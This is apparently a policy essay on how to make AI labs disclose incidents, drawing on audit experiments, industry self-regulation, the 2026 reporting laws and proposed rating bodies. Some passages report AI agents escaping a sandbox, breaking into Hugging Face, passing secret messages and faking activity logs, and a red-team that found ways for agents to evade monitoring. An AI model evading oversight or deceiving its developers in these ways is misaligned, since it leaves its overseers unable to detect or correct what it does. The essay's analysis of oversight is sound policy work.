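Duflo and colleagues tested a reform that changed both how auditors were chosen and how they were paid. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory hires. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost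 about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
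2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Their results differed most from the auditors' reports for particulates, a common air pollutant. Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% in the re-checks.

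The next table covers all pollutants. The first three rows follow from the article's estimates, and the last is the number of violations that auditors reported divided by the number that the re-checks found.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings within the limit, according to re-checks** | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| **Readings within the limit, according to auditors** | 84.5% | 66.9% |
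| **Difference (false reports of compliance)** | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| **Implied detection rate** | 35% | 86% |

The detection rates are upper limits because they assume that auditors never falsely reported a violation. On that assumption, the reform would reduce the smallest penalty that deters a violation from 5.7 to 2.3 if compliance costs 2, as disclosure does in the running example.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more pollution under the reformed rules than under the old ones, so the reform's effect wasn't only due to attracting better auditors. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution rose sharply in the reformed group when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

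About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better audits changed behaviour only where a bad result led to a serious penalty. Severe penalties, such as a closure warning or an order to cut off the electricity, made up fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% when it exceeded ten times the limit.

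The size of the group didn't matter because the regulator did the punishing. Hundreds of plants could hardly have punished one another.

This is the best evidence on how to keep a rater honest, and a rating body for AI labs could copy most of the design. A common fund could pay the rater, someone other than the lab could choose it, and a second team could recheck a sample of its verdicts. The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control. An AI audit would cost far more, but AI labs are much richer than the plants.

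The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A factory keeps polluting, so a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. An AI incident may be over in an hour, leaving a second team only the records the lab has kept. Re-checks of a rater would therefore need a rule against deleting logs. Random assignment also works better with dozens of auditors, and only a handful of organisations could assess a frontier lab. Each would need time to learn how the lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

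### Responsible Care and the missing penalty

American chemical companies had as much reason as the utilities to worry about one another's accidents. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and made it a condition of membership.

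The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. Every year, each of the roughly 180 members assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000.

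King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than comparable companies that stayed out. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then reduced their pollution faster than non-members.

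They suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look careful. A voluntary pledge among AI labs to disclose everything could have the same flaw. The labs with the most to hide would be keen to sign if nobody could check.

Responsible Care is only a partial test of peer monitoring, because members never formally reported their suspicions about one another. But the lack of a penalty was probably a bigger problem than poor information. The government published every large facility's emissions, so members could see who was lagging, and the association held thousands of meetings at which they could complain about it. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement, which could also be a problem for AI labs.

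The industry began by trusting its members to assess themselves, but its programme later turned to something closer to a rater. Basta, writing in the trade press, describes mandatory compliance and auditing. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped bring about improvements. He adds that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation for discipline.

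### Cyber threat sharing, where few contribute

Naghizadeh and Liu had cybersecurity in mind, a field in which the American government has run a large sharing scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. Companies and public bodies can send the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address. CISA removes personal details and passes the information on to all participants. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department, reviews the scheme.

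Only 2 of 188 participants sent anything in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). This is close to the outcome of the one-period game, in which nobody discloses. The scheme lacked nearly everything that could sustain more disclosure. Participants received the same information whether or not they contributed, and nobody checked whether they were holding anything back. The group was also large, and members joined and left.

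Other problems besides free-riding may explain why so few organisations shared information. Some participants had technical trouble, and CISA had no staff working only on the scheme in 2017 and 2018. The information was also of limited use (a low G in the model), since 11 of the 17 participants the inspector general asked said it lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. L was presumably low too, because a hostile internet address reveals much less about a company than an account of its own failure would. If so few organisations shared even these addresses, labs are unlikely to share their worst incidents just because a channel exists.

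The scheme then shrank. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows that the number of participants peaked at 304 in 2020 and had fallen to 105 by 2024. The Record reported that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. In 2024 the number of indicators rose about tenfold, to more than 10 million, but a single company supplied 89% of those in the collection open to all participants. A count of reports can therefore make a scheme look healthy even when nearly all participants report nothing. A count of published AI incidents would be just as misleading, since one candid lab could account for most of them.

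Participants can't be sure that sharing will stay legally safe either. Banks, utilities and other industries are asking Congress to extend to 2035 the law that shields them from liability when they share information about cyber threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A stopgap measure keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026.

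### Aviation and the cost of reporting

Aviation regulators instead reduced the risk people take when they file a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to the space agency NASA, which can't penalise airlines and pilots as the FAA can. NASA guarantees anonymity to people who report, and they receive some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator, and credit NASA's role with winning people's trust.

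If confidentiality and legal protection cut L from 2 to 0.5 in the model's four-lab example, the smallest penalty that works under the usual rater falls from 2.67 to 0.67, and the patience needed under perfect monitoring falls from two thirds to one sixth. A modest threat would then be enough, even with a mediocre rater.

But reports to NASA come mostly from individuals, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who describe what they saw or did. A company that could lose a large contract by reporting may need much more reassurance. Anonymity is also easier to protect among thousands of pilots than among half a dozen labs.

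### Do AI labs share the damage from an accident?

INPO's members knew from the start that one operator's accident would hurt them all. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry. Responsible Care suggests that shared damage isn't enough by itself to make companies behave well, but it should still make disclosure easier to sustain.

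Suppose each rival that reads a lab's report avoids accidents that would have cost the reporting lab H. With three rivals, the net cost of disclosing is 2 − 3H instead of 2. If H is 0.3, the net cost falls to 1.1, and the smallest effective penalty falls from 2.67 to 1.47. If H is more than two thirds, a lab would disclose without any threat of a penalty. But H can be negative, because a lab may win customers when a rival has an accident. If H is −0.3, the net cost rises to 2.9 and the smallest effective penalty rises to 3.87.

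Nobody seems to have measured H for frontier labs, and the incidents of 2026 provide mixed evidence. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so scrutiny has extended beyond one company. But fifteen states addressed their demand to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach only to OpenAI, and Anthropic was still able to go public in November after months of bad news about both labs.

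Labs also compete for customers more directly than utilities did when they founded INPO. Most of those utilities served separate regions, so one couldn't take over its neighbour's customers after an accident, whereas a company that loses confidence in one AI model can switch to another quite easily. There also appears to be no AI equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act to make labs pay for one another's disasters.

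Whether one lab's accident hurts or helps its rivals probably depends on how bad the accident is. A false tip to the police embarrasses one lab, and its rivals may benefit. A disaster that killed many people could bring harsh regulation or a halt to development for all of them. Labs would therefore have the strongest shared interest in warnings that could prevent a catastrophe, though those warnings may also be the most damaging to publish. Now that Anthropic's shares trade alongside those of Alphabet and Meta, researchers could begin to test this by checking whether one lab's bad news lowers or raises the others' share prices.

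## Would a duty to report make labs look less hard for incidents?

Fines, grades and audits can push a lab to report what it knows, but a lab can't report an incident it never noticed. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that a firm usually knows about its own breaches, but AI labs often don't know about their incidents. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI learned of several only by searching huge numbers of old transcripts and test runs. A lab that had skipped the search would have had nothing to report, and it would still have counted as disclosing fully because full disclosure covers only what a lab knows.

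### What a search is worth to a lab

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this choice for manufacturers. A firm does not know at first how much harm its product causes, but it can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can hide bad results, because customers can't tell whether a silent firm ran the tests. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish whatever it finds. The results are then worth less to it, so fewer firms pay for them.

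Suppose searching a quarter's transcripts lowers a lab's payoff by 1 and has an even chance of finding an incident. Finding one lets the lab fix the fault, which raises its payoff by 3, while reporting the incident lowers it by 2. If the lab is free to keep quiet, searching changes its payoff by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 on average. If it must report what it finds, the average change is 0.5 × (3 − 2) − 1 = −0.5, so it does better not to search.

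A rater who judges only whether a lab reports everything it knows has the same effect. With the penalty of 2.67 worked out earlier, hiding a known incident lowers a lab's payoff by an extra 2 on average, as much as reporting it does. Either way, searching leaves the lab 0.5 worse off, so it doesn't search and keeps its clean rating. A heavier penalty would not change this, because a lab that knows of no incident can't be penalized for hiding one. The result may even be worse than having no rater, since without one the lab would have searched, hidden the incident and at least repaired its own model.

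Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. They argue that voluntary disclosure can be better because firms that test more also find more good news, which they publish. This argument is weaker for incidents, because most of what a search finds is bad. On the other hand, firms in their model can't make a product safer after testing it, whereas a lab can often fix what it finds.

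They also assume that each firm makes a different product, so one firm's results reveal nothing about another's. But labs can learn from each other's reports, which gives them another reason not to search. If there is a 60% chance that a rival's report will reveal the same fault, a lab's own search is worth only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 when it finds something. The lab then wouldn't search even if it were allowed to hide the result.

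These arguments are theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI labs. The large searches of 2026 suggest that labs sometimes have strong reasons to look for incidents, perhaps because in those cases they expected outsiders to find them anyway. But few of the incidents fell under a legal duty to report, so the searches don't show what labs would do under a broad duty.

### When the penalty also falls on ignorance

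*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) reached a different result for cyber breaches. In its model, a breach at one of two firms can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects to an authority, which passes on the lessons. The authority audits some of the firms that report nothing and fines any that it finds had a breach.

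Without audits, no firm reports. If reporting costs L, the fine is S and the chance of an audit is a, a firm reports when

a ≥ L/(L + S).

A firm that fails an audit incurs both L and S, because its breach becomes known anyway. With L = 0.2 and S = 1, the authority must audit at least 17% of silent firms. The formula for this minimum is the rater's penalty formula without false alarms, with a in place of α and L + S in place of P.

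The audits can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that missed it, and both pay the fine. That is hard on an honest firm, but it gives every firm a reason to look. Suppose the rater in the example above punished a lab for any unreported incident, whether or not the lab knew about it, and the expected penalty per incident was 2. The lab would then lose 1 on average if it didn't search and 0.5 if it searched and reported, so it would search.

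A lab under a reporting duty might even search too much for incidents. In a companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms under such a duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Whether a duty makes labs search less or more therefore depends largely on whether they can be punished for incidents they didn't know about.

Laube and Böhme find that a duty backed by audits is most useful when breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, firms detect their own breaches well, and the authority spreads the lessons effectively. Frontier labs may meet the first condition, if similar training gives their models similar faults. The other three conditions fit the labs' situation less well. Disclosing a serious incident can be expensive, and labs took months to notice some of the incidents of 2026. California's emergency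 office, which receives reports under the state's law, may pass them to other officials but has no duty to tell rival labs what went wrong.

### Rating the search itself

Polinsky and Shavell point out that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly regulate how hard firms look. In practice it knows too little to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require a test of how long the cables last.

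A rater with access to a lab could judge how well the lab searches for incidents as well as what it reports. The rater could check what share of test runs the lab monitors, how long it keeps the logs and who reads the alerts. It could also plant fake incidents in the transcripts and count how many the lab finds. In the example, a penalty of just over 0.5 for not searching would be enough to make the lab search, even though it would have to report what it found.

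A duty to keep logs would help too. It can't force a lab to read them, but an auditor could read them later, which makes it riskier for the lab not to look. GovAI wants regulators to specify what data labs must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions back to its developer, both of which would raise the detection rate.

Credit for early reports encourages labs to look for incidents only if the reporting period starts when the incident happens. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a lab that doesn't look for incidents won't miss the deadline. Suppose a lab would lose only 0.5 by reporting, rather than 2, if it reported within a month of the event. It would then gain 0.5 × (3 − 0.5) − 1 = 0.25 by searching promptly and reporting what it found.

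A badly drafted duty to report can give labs a reason to look less hard for incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has reason to skip risk assessments, or do them carelessly, if the duty is triggered only by an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. California comes close to this. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish a framework for managing such risks, but the state does not prescribe its contents.

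### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What labs must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
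| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House task force | Process still under design | Incidents involving developers' models | Immediately | No statute sets one |
| Australia's plan | Announced in November 2026 | Incidents at frontier developers | "Rapid" | Not yet law |

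Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same words. The report can be very short. SB 53 requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text on CounselStack.

The European reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Under the code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, a lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. GovAI objects that nobody independent has to investigate afterwards.

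Soon after the White House task force made its demand in October, federal agencies published guidance that defines a "control incident". According to Hoefer, the term covers cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the lab is affected. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, and they ask labs to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The guidance's definition is much closer than California's to the meaning of "incident" used here, but labs don't have to follow it.

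Australia's government announced its plan on 10 November. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* lists independent evaluations of models and security controls alongside rapid reporting.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the outlet that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

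Nobody was hurt, so the breach could have counted only under the clause on models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it met every condition of that clause.

The deception itself may well have occurred. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These details emerged after Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills.

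The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that left Hugging Face with some repairs to make did far less harm than that, although one could argue that agents able to escape and hack another company make such a disaster more likely.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated, even though the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. The threshold also gives labs a reason not to look, because a lab that never examines whether its model deceived it may never discover a critical safety incident it would have to report.

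### Do the penalties matter?

Law can reduce the penalty that a rating body's flag must carry. With the usual rater, that penalty has to be 2.67. If the law adds an expected fine of 1 for hiding an incident, concealment saves the lab only 1, and the necessary penalty falls to 1.33. Legal protection that halved the disclosure cost would have the same effect. For incidents that leave no outside trace, if compulsory access to internal records raised the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.8, the necessary penalty would fall from 40 to 2.67.

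California's fine adds very little deterrence. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, enforceable by the attorney general. If reporting an incident would cost a lab $30 million, the state would have to catch 30/31 of concealed incidents, or 97%, to deter concealment under Laube and Böhme's formula. If the report stayed confidential and cost the lab only $200,000, 17% would be enough. The European fine is far larger. A lab with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could face a penalty of $600 million, and a 5% chance of discovery would then deter it from hiding an incident that would cost $30 million to report, assuming regulators imposed the full amount.

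California also has few ways to detect violations. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no state law requires labs to be audited. The state relies mainly on tips from the public and employees. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report safety risks, and according to the National Law Review, it also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

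California's government wants to change this. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, asked for advice on a definition that would include a range of loss-of-control incidents. The recommendations followed in November but are not law. They would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)), but California bills usually take effect the following January. Moses notes that a faster start normally needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure or emergency powers.

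The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also supports a stronger law. OpenAI may have changed its mind, but the model also predicts this support from a lab that already discloses. In the four-lab example, a lab gets −2 if it discloses alone and 1 if the law makes its rivals disclose too.

### Safe harbours and negligence

GovAI's September brief combines its wider reporting duties, which would cover near misses, with some protection for labs. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Labs would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they did. The brief also proposes pilot schemes for safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Kolt and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024, along with a bond that developers would pay in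 advance and get back gradually for reporting in good faith.

A safe harbour lowers L, so it encourages labs both to search and to report. But immunity can also shield negligence. Suppose an incident has a 50% chance of happening and would cost a lab 3 in damages, and the lab can prevent it by spending 1 on a precaution. The precaution is worth buying, because it avoids an expected loss of 1.5. If the lab can instead escape the damages by filing a report that costs it 0.5, its expected loss without the precaution is only 0.25, so it won't buy the precaution.

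Protecting the report instead of the lab avoids most of this problem. A court could refuse to accept the report as evidence but still let victims sue using other records. In the example, the lab would then expect to lose 0.5 × (3 + 0.5) = 1.75 without the precaution, so it would still buy the precaution. But a report that leads victims to other evidence still exposes the lab, so L falls by less. Lawmakers could also exclude reckless conduct from the protection, much as the aviation system excludes deliberate violations.

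Liability can even help keep labs searching. Polinsky and Shavell show that the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. This is because customers can count on compensation, so news about the risk no longer affects what they buy. Strict liability would make it more valuable for a lab to find a fault before it does more damage. If fixing the fault also saved the lab 2 in future damages, a successful search would be worth 5 instead of 3. The lab would then gain 0.5 × (5 − 2) − 1 = 0.5 by searching, even with a duty to report and no safe harbour.

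Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and for accountability. They cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but can't punish anyone. A similar investigator for AI incidents could question a lab's engineers in confidence while a regulator built its own case from the logs.

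## Which bodies could rate AI labs or carry their suspicions today?

The rating body in Naghizadeh and Liu's model must decide every period whether each lab has withheld anything, which is harder than investigating a known accident. No organisation appears to make such judgements about frontier labs yet. Three of the labs plan to set up a body that might, and a few existing organisations do parts of the job or could pass on what labs suspect about one another.

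### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also published plans. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role (Constantin 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). The companies were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

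The labs first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). By late September the three labs intended to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have launched anything by early December.

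A Chinese summary of that reporting, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the authority four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

Rules on incident reports would set out what a lab must report, but somebody would still have to check that it did. The authority would become a rater in the model's sense only if it, or an auditor it certified, compared a lab's reports with the lab's internal records. The published accounts of the plan don't mention such a check. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources.

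The labs also haven't set out the authority's enforcement powers. FINRA's powers come from law. A broker that deals with the American public generally has to belong, and the federal securities regulator oversees FINRA's work. FINRA can fine or expel a member, and expulsion can end a brokerage's business. An AI lab could leave a voluntary authority right after a bad rating and keep selling. The labs could give the authority some power by contract, for instance by letting it keep part of a deposit after a flag. They could also adopt FINRA's rule that members must report certain events within 30 days of when they knew, or should have known, about them. The "should have known" standard would give labs a reason to look for incidents.

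Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, 李 reports, though the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Their absence would also be a problem for the three founders. In the running example, three labs that disclose without the fourth only break even, so they have no gains to protect by punishing a concealer. If each report were worth 1.5 instead of 1, the three would get 1 each and need a discount factor of two thirds, the same as four labs under the original numbers. An authority with three members can therefore work, but only if the labs learn more from one another's reports than the example assumes.

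Some outsiders think the plan is meant to keep membership narrow. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with those labs, so he has an interest in weaker rules for newcomers. But if companies like his believe the authority exists to keep them out, they will not join it, and each member will have fewer reports to learn from. 李 also quotes doubts from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

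Much therefore depends on decisions that the labs have not announced. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July) argued that design choices would decide whether a regulator modeled on FINRA worked. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found varied proposals without clear rules.

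### Auditors that the labs hire themselves

Auditors will probably arrive sooner. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each board to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

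Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to each hire an auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so an auditor could start work before its client has decided which standards the audit will use. There is no deadline for completing the audits.

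An auditor of internal controls could ask for the internal records that a rater needs, but it is unknown whether the labs will hand them over or whether anyone will ask the auditors to look for unreported incidents. The bigger gap is that the voluntary accord on AI standards sends each auditor's findings to the audited company's own board, although Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If Google's auditor found a hidden incident, Anthropic and OpenAI might never learn of it, so they couldn't respond. The board could still dismiss the managers responsible, which might deter some concealment without any help from rivals.

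Each company also chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The labs could fix both weaknesses fairly easily by copying the Gujarat reform and having each auditor publish one line a quarter stating whether it had found an incident that the lab knew about and had not reported. The line would not have to reveal what the incident was, because Naghizadeh and Liu's rater needs only two possible verdicts.

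Congress may impose something stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before it in December. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These evaluators wouldn't depend on the lab for income, but they might depend on politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A lab on good terms with the government might therefore receive gentler verdicts than its rivals.

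### How to pay a rater that labs can read

Even an honest rater may not work hard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies buy assessments from private regulators. They compare two ways for the government to reward the regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays it unless it is found to have missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. They recommend the vigilant incentive because companies are likely to learn how much effort a regulator makes and adjust their behaviour to it.

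The same problem can arise with incident reports. A lab can see which records a rater asks for, so it might conceal incidents only when the inspection is cursory. Suppose a thorough inspection costs the rater 1 more than a cursory one, a cursory one catches one concealment in ten, and the rater earns a bounty of 5 for each concealment it catches. A thorough rater then finds no concealment and loses 1, while a cursory rater earns 0.5 on average. Raising the bounty makes cursory inspection even more attractive.

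Now suppose the rater gets a fee of 5 every quarter but forfeits it if a concealment it missed comes to light. The thorough rater keeps 4 after its costs. If half of all missed concealments come to light, the cursory rater loses its fee 45% of the time and keeps 2.75 on average, so a rater earns more by being thorough. With a fee of 5, this holds as long as at least 22% of missed concealments come to light. For an incident that leaves no trace outside the lab, the figure might be 5%, and the fee would then have to be at least 22 times the extra cost of a thorough inspection. Surprise re-checks of the rater's work, as in Gujarat, would be cheaper.

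In the disclosure game, vigilant pay would also let a rater protect its fee by flagging every lab, since it would then never miss a concealment. To prevent this, the rater would have to forfeit its fee for flags overturned on appeal as well as for missed concealments.

Hassabis expected most of the money for his proposed body to come from industry. This need not compromise the body if every member pays a fixed levy, because the rater would then have no reason to please any particular lab. If labs could take their fees to another rater, the body would have the same incentive to please them that credit rating agencies have to please the issuers who pay them.

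### Scorecards and outside investigators

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, and no company scored higher than C+. Each company gets its own public grades, as it must in the model. The institute doesn't depend on the labs for money, but a lab with a bad grade can cite the institute's campaigning as evidence of bias.

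The panel works mainly from published material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. One of the six areas, information sharing, includes incident reporting, but the panel can judge only what a company has promised or visibly done. A scorecard can therefore increase the harm to a company after somebody else has exposed its concealment, but it hardly raises the chance of exposure. A low grade mostly brings embarrassment, since no regulator or insurer is known to act on it automatically.

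METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has seen much more of the inside of a lab. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks to test the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

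This comes close to rating how well a lab searches for incidents, but it doesn't assess whether OpenAI had reported the ones it found. The access also depended on OpenAI's consent, and a lab with something to hide could refuse. Two people can test a monitoring system in three weeks, but they could not read a lab's records every quarter, because Anthropic's search alone covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. An outside reader can still be useful before reading anything. Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to the intrusion it had overlooked.

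METR might also have a role in the planned authority. 李 lists METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among the possible scientific advisers, but cautions that the labs had not approached everyone on the list. If she took the post, she would have to stay out of any decision on certifying METR as an auditor.

### What labs could tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for labs to share suspicions. It has six members, and Naghizadeh and Liu's result on belief-sharing requires at least three. But the members' existing agreement covers only technical information, and the Forum has not described, in its 2026 issue brief or elsewhere, any activity in which members judge one another's candour. A member can share useful warnings about hackers every month without anyone asking what it has left out about its own models.

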